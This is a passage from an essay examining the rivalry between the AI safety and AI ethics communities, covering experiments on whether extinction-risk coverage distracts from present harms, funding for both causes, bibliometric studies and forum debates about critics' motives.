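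The result closest to the effect that critics describe came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this just missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the difference was a statistically insignificant 0.11 points in the opposite direction, so the result in the second was probably due to chance.

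Hoes's summary, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, is more cautious than the paper's title. She said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The caution is justified, because participants answered right after reading, and the questionnaire put present harms in front of them. Someone who never thinks about biased hiring software can still call it serious when asked. The experiments are good evidence that fear of extinction usually doesn't make people discount present harms, but they don't show whether editors and legislators spend less time on those harms. They also measure public concern rather than grants, appointments or prestige, which the status and funding-rivalry explanations are about.

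The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries about extinction, discussed the paper on LessWrong and called its result "rather definitive". He also thought anyone should have expected it, since learning a new reason to fear something seldom makes the other reasons less frightening. His reading that headlines about extinction clearly increase concern about immediate harms goes further than the data, because only the increase in the first experiment remained significant after the correction.

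Mowshowitz also quoted Narayanan, a frequent critic of claims about extinction risk, who responded to the paper by admitting that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. Narayanan had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the effect on individual opinions, which the experiments test, from the effect on the coalitions that influence policy, and he thought that fears about the second had not come true either. In his view, the two coalitions had often benefited from each other since Biden's order, though they were generally unwilling to work together. This is one well-informed critic's judgement, but it went against his earlier position.

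Mowshowitz then made the opposite complaint, that AI ethics was "poisoning the well" for extinction risk. He said the word "safety" had become so unpopular in the American administration that officials were hard to reach on the subject. He therefore rejected the idea that the causes compete for attention but accepted that one can damage another by association, which is similar to the mechanism Byrnes described. A commenter pointed out that the experiments did not test whether worry about present harms reduces worry about extinction, and feared that people who think a short-term harm is the real problem would draw money and talent away from alignment research. Such complaints exist, though Häggström found them rare among safety researchers.

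### Money and access to government

Funding for AI safety has grown greatly since Grunewald wrote. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026 whose figures are often guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's total AI safety giving at $400 million in 2025 and forecasts $1 billion for 2026. It also forecasts increases from $60 million to $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and from nothing to $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation over the same period. The digest's 2025 figures add up to about $550 million, with some double counting. The 2026 forecasts are less certain, and Coefficient Giving had warned in March that its AI spending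 might not increase dramatically that year.

Funding for work on present harms has also grown, from a lower base. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged $500 million over five years through a coalition called Humanity AI, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI*. That is about $100 million a year across democracy, education, culture, labour and security, so AI ethics organisations will receive only part of it. The coalition made its first joint grants in May 2026, according to Almeida (2026), *Ten Foundations, $18 Million, One Open Call*. Causeartist's *Humanity AI awards $18M to shape AI for the public good* lists DAIR and the AI Now Institute among the organisations that received $500,000 each.

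As in the newspaper example, present harms seem to be getting more money but probably a smaller share. The two sides are hard to compare properly because universities and governments also fund fairness research, and some of the money in the safety digest goes to present harms, since the OpenAI Foundation's programme includes the effects of AI on young people.

The two sides also get most of their money from different sources. Alexander made this point when he argued that safety donors would otherwise turn to pandemics or nuclear war. Coefficient Giving says it still faces "zero-sum budget decisions", but these are among its own funds, which also cover causes such as malaria, housing and farm animals. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that several of the main safety donors have much of their wealth in AI, so a crash in the value of AI companies would threaten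 safety budgets. This dependence also gives critics a reason to distrust safety funding.

The two causes have at least one funder in common. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI, and the foundation's page *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $450,000 in grants in 2025 and 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings where scientists discuss how to reduce AI risks. A foundation that funds both causes has to divide its budget between them, but these grants are tiny compared with what Humanity AI has promised.

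Grant totals also cannot show whether anyone feels like a rival, since even researchers with secure funding can resent losing influence.

Some AI safety money pays the salaries of people working in government. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to Lazzaro's (2023) summary in Fortune. Some of them came through the Horizon Institute, which had started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. On the EA Forum, *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA* interpreted the report as implying that fellows might sympathise with the big AI companies or care about the wrong risks. One commenter agreed that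 effective altruist funders' closeness to AI companies deserved discussion.

Competition between the two groups is most plausible over lawmakers' attention. A senator can listen to only a few advisers on AI, and a movement that pays for advisers has an advantage over one that can't. That gives some support to Metcalf's complaint about how much "oxygen" such fellowships take up. But who paid the fellows doesn't show how they spent their time. A proper test would measure whether offices with a fellow did more or less on bias and privacy than similar offices without one.

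*AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, October 2026) reports that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the safety movement will fund reporting on AI. If the money pays for additional reporters, it could increase coverage of both kinds of harm, much as Byrnes expected any big story to do.

Critics still make the distraction argument, often as a claim about corporate strategy. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies respond to the threat of regulation by flooding the debate with future risks. An experiment on newspaper readers cannot refute this, because a company could delay a law without changing public opinion.

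### Two research fields with little contact

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by keywords. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. Just over half of these authors had used keywords from both fields, so the separation is less complete than that figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller attribute the gap more to social and institutional barriers, including separate funding, than to intellectual ones. But they measured co-authorship, and people who study different problems would seldom write together even if they got on well.

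Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score 3,555 papers, about half on AI ethics and half on AI safety, on how much each paper engages with the other field and how far it combines the two fields' concerns. They checked a sample of the scores themselves. Of the papers, 95.4 percent did not engage substantially with the other field. Only 32 papers (1.48 percent of the ethics papers and 0.34 percent of the safety papers) attacked or dismissed it. The higher rate among ethics papers matches the direction of Häggström's finding, but open hostility is very rare in both literatures.

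That is hard to reconcile with a rivalry that occupies most researchers, although researchers are unlikely to express a rivalry in a journal article. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that their collection may miss what people write on social media and on forums such as LessWrong. They also found that the two fields' concerns lead to different answers on whether companies should release their models for anyone to download. Safety researchers worry that people will misuse such models, while ethicists worry about who controls AI if companies keep the models to themselves.

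They did not analyse funding. They write that private money, lobbying and geopolitics "may be the primary drivers" of confrontation between the fields, and leave the question to other researchers.

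## Other explanations in forum threads, and how common the rivalry view is

Some people on the EA Forum did think critics of AI safety wanted money. In a 2023 thread under James Herbert's quick takes, one commenter said that some critics were analytic philosophers who competed with effective altruists for "funding and clout", while Gebru and her colleagues at DAIR sincerely saw effective altruism as a power-hungry movement that provides cover for big technology companies. The commenter expected more from working with DAIR than with the philosophers, because its researchers had the technical skill to help the British government's AI taskforce test models.

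Byrnes's explanation differs from this commenter's on both the motive and who has it. Byrnes had rejected the idea that the complaint was about scarce money. His main example of someone who would lose respect if the public accepted extinction risk was Gebru, whom the commenter considered sincere.

The commenter's evidence was that one philosopher had complained about the taskforce and had tagged its chair, Ian Hogarth, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, in posts about his own essays. Someone might do that because they want a grant or because they think a donor is spending a lot of money on the wrong problem. Philosophers are at least plausible rivals for funding, since effective altruist donors already pay for research in moral philosophy, whereas Alexander had argued that these donors would not pay for work on algorithmic bias.

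Another user doubted that the critics divide so neatly, because the philosopher's view of AI safety differed from Gebru's mainly in being less hostile. This user also expected little from working with DAIR, whose objections to effective altruism were philosophical as well as technical. Someone else asked why people paid so much attention to "loud grumpy twitter people", and had seen no evidence that most people who attend FAccT are hostile. The papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined support this view. Hardly any of them attacked the other field, and half came from ethics conferences, including FAccT.

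### One-sided hostility and left-wing politics

An EA Forum user called JWS wrote a quick take in 2023 about the growing hostility on Twitter since the extinction statement, and thought it came mainly from the ethics side. JWS called the dispute a textbook case of mistake theory against conflict theory, a distinction that Alexander had popularised. Mistake theorists treat a political disagreement as an error that evidence and argument could correct, while conflict theorists treat it as a struggle between groups with opposed interests. JWS apparently meant that safety researchers were looking for misunderstandings while their critics were trying to win. JWS wrote that if the other player keeps defecting, "it's probably time to start defecting back", but also asked readers to show that this pessimism was wrong.

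The status explanation is itself a conflict theory, because a safety advocate who sees the distraction argument as a way of competing for respect no longer treats it as a mistake. In the Herbert thread, a pessimistic commenter went further and wrote that left-wing ethicists saw a "direct zero-sum conflict over public attention and power". The commenter introduced this as a way to vent frustration and conceded that their impression came from a biased sample.

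Other users doubted that all the hostility came from one side. One of them listed machine learning researchers outside AI safety who are harsh about AI ethics, popular writers close to effective altruism, such as Alexander, and anonymous trolls. An ethics researcher who hears from all of them could reasonably conclude that the safety community is involved. Another user's impression was that safety researchers consider fairness research "somewhere between useless and negligibly positive". On LessWrong, one user compared AI safety to the FBI and AI ethics to "a mall cop", who makes shoppers feel good and discourages the occasional troublemaker. Häggström looked for calls on the other side to step back, but contempt like this is seldom expressed that way.

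Several forum users blamed left-wing politics, and Häggström develops the idea in his essay. He argues that critics such as Gebru and Torres tend to see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and therefore have trouble making sense of a catastrophe that would kill everyone alike. They may then accept weak arguments against the risk because doing so relieves their discomfort. Häggström calls this part speculative. He arrives at his explanation much as Byrnes arrived at the status explanation. He finds the critics' arguments against extinction risk weak or missing and so looks for a psychological cause, but people who think a claim is absurd often don't bother to refute it well.

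Climate change is a problem for Häggström's explanation. Many people on the left treat it as a threat to humanity as a whole, and Torres has attacked longtermists for not calling it an existential risk. Häggström could answer that climate change fits an explanation based on privilege, since it does the most damage in poor countries. But Torres can clearly imagine a disaster that affects everyone, having written that a worldwide catastrophe is nearly inevitable unless technological progress slows down. Brennan, who quotes this, adds that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

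Politics can also shape people's priorities without distorting their judgement. Bristow and colleagues describe the values of AI safety as mainly utilitarian, concerned with the greatest number of people, including future ones. They describe the values of AI ethics as more egalitarian, giving priority to people who are already badly off. An egalitarian can choose to work on wrongful arrests as sincerely as a utilitarian chooses to work on extinction risk. Roytburg and Miller similarly contrast safety researchers, who treat AI as a problem of control, with ethicists, who treat it as a problem of justice.

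### Harms that AI safety researchers helped to cause

In the Herbert thread, the user Remmelt argued that the hostility looks one-sided only if people judge it by what each side says. In Remmelt's account, AI safety researchers had worked and socialised with people at the large AI companies, helped develop general-purpose models, and spread the idea that AGI was coming. Remmelt said ethics researchers were responding "with words" to the resulting harm. They had far less influence over the companies, so they put public pressure on those who had more. Remmelt expected downvotes, but at least one reader called the comment very helpful.

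Häggström rejects Torres's conclusions but reports two things that support this account. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all at least say they care about AI safety while racing to build more capable systems. Until about 2022, talk of slowing AI down was also more or less taboo among safety researchers, who feared looking like Luddites. According to Häggström, Torres expects even the safety researchers who now want a slowdown to join the race for superintelligence once they think they can control it. That expectation alone would give Torres a reason to distrust them.

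Another grievance concerns Gebru's departure from Google. In a later discussion of how to respond to Torres, one EA Forum user wrote that people worried about extinction had given her almost no support, and could not find any prominent effective altruists on a list of people who had. The user also blamed an OpenAI founder who worried about extinction for starting a race that had led to scams, plagiarism and data theft. Someone replied that supporting Gebru might have been a way to show solidarity with very little effort, and might have kept her and Torres from becoming allies.

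The timing fits, since Gebru left Google a year before the Twitter thread in which she quoted Torres. But missing names on a list are weak evidence that people refused to help. This grievance also cannot explain criticism from people such as Mitchell or Richards, who had no part in the events at Google. Remmelt's explanation covers more people and accounts for anger, which disbelief in extinction risk does not fully explain.

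### Different expectations of AI progress

The two sides also disagree about how likely uncontrollable AI is, and Bristow and colleagues write that this affects whether each side believes the other is acting in good faith. This helps explain why both sides have theories about their opponents' motives. People who find a danger absurd will wonder what those who warn about it stand to gain, and people who find it obvious will wonder the same about those who deny it.

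The pessimistic commenter in the Herbert thread saw little chance of reconciliation unless AI became capable enough to make extinction risk more salient. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. People who dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect" in 2023 badly underestimated them. But people could still be able to control a very capable system, so a critic can accept this progress and still doubt that AI will kill everyone.

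If disbelief in AI's abilities were the main cause of the dispute, AI progress since 2023 should have softened it. One EA Forum post on the politics of AI describes signs that ethicists are "increasingly aligning with AI safety concerns" and that safety researchers now recognise more social problems than they used to, but this is one writer's impression. A better test would follow the same critics over several years and check whether those who changed their minds about AI's abilities also became less hostile.

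### Replies to Torres

A pseudonymous blog alleges that Torres turned against effective altruists and longtermists after personal rejections, such as failing to get a job, and some forum users have repeated the allegation. In a 2021 comment thread, a commenter who was apparently Torres called a related claim about a private exchange a lie. Another forum user responded to the allegation by saying that sourced claims still need a reply, and that many readers who agree with Torres have no such history.

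The longer replies on the forum address what Torres wrote. Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, accepted many of the criticisms of the philosopher Nick Bostrom but argued that newer versions of longtermism avoid them. Torres had objected that longtermists treat a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction as equal to saving thousands of lives. Belfield replied that the reduction need not be tiny. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and Belfield thought that good policies, such as arms control, could reduce existential risk by 1 to 10 percent. Torres had also accused longtermists of supporting white supremacy by favouring rich countries. Belfield called this ironic, since longtermists argue on behalf of future people, who have no vote and cannot defend themselves.

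Commenters on Belfield's post were angrier, and several discussed Torres's motives. A co-director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, whom Torres had also criticized, agreed that a movement from elite British universities and the San Francisco Bay Area needs people from other backgrounds. But he thought Torres's hostility made this harder, because it put off those people and hardened the views of anyone who disagreed.

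*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, another forum post, accuses Torres of selective quotation. Torres quoted Bostrom as saying that the first four priorities should all be to reduce existential risk, but left out the opening words, "For standard utilitarians". Bostrom was working out the implications of a moral theory he does not hold. The post also separates three questions about climate change: whether longtermists care about it, whether it could permanently end civilisation, and whether to call it an existential risk. It argues that someone can answer no to the last two and still want to prevent climate change. The closest it comes to a theory of motive is the remark that Torres seems to have set out to prove longtermism dangerous, which is a charge of bias that does not involve grants or status.

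Häggström found a similar omission in Torres and Gebru's paper on TESCREAL. They quote Hinton's remark that extinction is the more serious threat, but leave out the end of it, where he says that confronting bias and discrimination is also urgent. If the omission was deliberate, it suggests hostility. However, people convinced their opponents are dangerous often quote them unfairly, whether or not the two sides are competing for anything.

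Brennan argues that Torres, too, wants a utopia, with lower birth rates and no economic growth, and that the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively about what the utopia ought to look like". This is hard to reconcile with Brennan's other claim, that the real disagreement is about facts, but Torres is not mainly a rival for money or respect on either account. In the EA Forum discussion of Brennan's essay, one user tried to reconstruct Torres's charge of eugenics as a complaint about moving money from the global poor to privileged people in rich countries. Another thought Torres more likely meant transhumanists' hope of using genetic engineering to give children better abilities, and the first user accepted the correction.

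### Calls for an alliance

Other forum writers wanted the two sides to work together. Gideon Futerman argued on the EA Forum in 2023 that both kinds of harm come from the power of a few AI companies to make decisions for everyone else. In his view, the companies are using the promise of AGI to excuse the damage they do now if language models only imitate understanding, and they are risking everyone's lives if superintelligence is near. In both cases he wanted a broad coalition to slow or stop the research, using competition law, copyright suits and controls on computing power. He cited his own field, solar geoengineering, as a precedent, because much smaller coalitions had held back that technology for at least a decade.

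One commenter warned that allies with different goals dilute each other's demands, and that safety researchers might stop saying things their new allies found weird. Another objected that AI's capability matters a great deal, because if AI cannot cause extinction, its benefits may well outweigh its harms. Futerman replied that even a stupid system could cause a catastrophe if somebody connected it to nuclear command. This is true, but as the commenter said, that risk calls for a much narrower remedy than stopping AI research.

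In the later discussion about Torres, one user imagined a council where 30 percent of the members worry about present harms and 30 percent about extinction. If the two groups fight each other, neither gets anything, but together they have a majority and can pass a bill that deals with both. Another user asked whether, in practice, if effective altruists funded work on present harms, they would do so because it does more good than mosquito nets or extinction research, or to win the goodwill of possible allies. In that case the two causes would compete for money, but only because safety donors had decided to fund both.

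Alexander also called for an alliance. In December 2022, after users had found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions, he wrote that people who want less racist AI and people who fear that AI will kill them "need to get on the same side right away". He argued that the leading companies did not know how to control their systems, so neither group could get what it wanted. Häggström quotes this with approval and ends his essay by asking the two sides to unite against the accelerationists.

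### How many people hold the rivalry view

On the EA Forum, Byrnes's post had a score of 92 and nine comments, while Futerman's had a score of 59 and 11 comments. This is poor evidence that readers preferred Byrnes's explanation to an alliance, because the posts appeared at different times and the votes are weighted. Byrnes also asked safety advocates not to belittle present harms, and readers could upvote the post for that advice without accepting his theory about the critics. Most commenters either objected to the theory or proposed another meaning of "distraction".

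No survey appears to have asked forum users why they think AI ethics researchers criticise AI safety, so nobody knows how many attribute the criticism to rivalry over status or funding. Several people proposed versions of this explanation, and others on the same forums disagreed. Even a careful count of comments would be misleading, because people with strong feelings about the dispute are more likely to write about it.

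Accounts from outside the forums don't establish how common the rivalry view is either. Bristow and colleagues cite only Byrnes's post as an example of safety advocates dismissing ethicists' concerns as arguments about status. This shows that the post was known outside the forum, but not that many people agreed with it. Their description is also a little unfair to Byrnes, who accepted that present harms are real and applied his theory only to the claim that extinction risk distracts from them. Bristow and colleagues think that both the press and social media exaggerate the conflict. Häggström treats the perceived competition for attention and resources as the most salient feature of the dispute, but none of his three psychological explanations is about status or funding.

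It is also unknown whether the view has become more or less common on the forums since 2023. In 2025, Mowshowitz complained about the effects of AI ethics, not about what ethicists want. Academics were still writing about competition in 2026. In the abstract of a new version of his essay, Häggström says the perceived conflict over a fixed pool of attention and resources rests mostly on misunderstandings. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) calls financial interests and competitive drives "contributing factors" in the divide but says it is simplistic to treat them as the only cause. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define the divide partly as a struggle over scarce attention and funding, and write that systematically assessing the two communities' incentives would require anthropological and sociological fieldwork.
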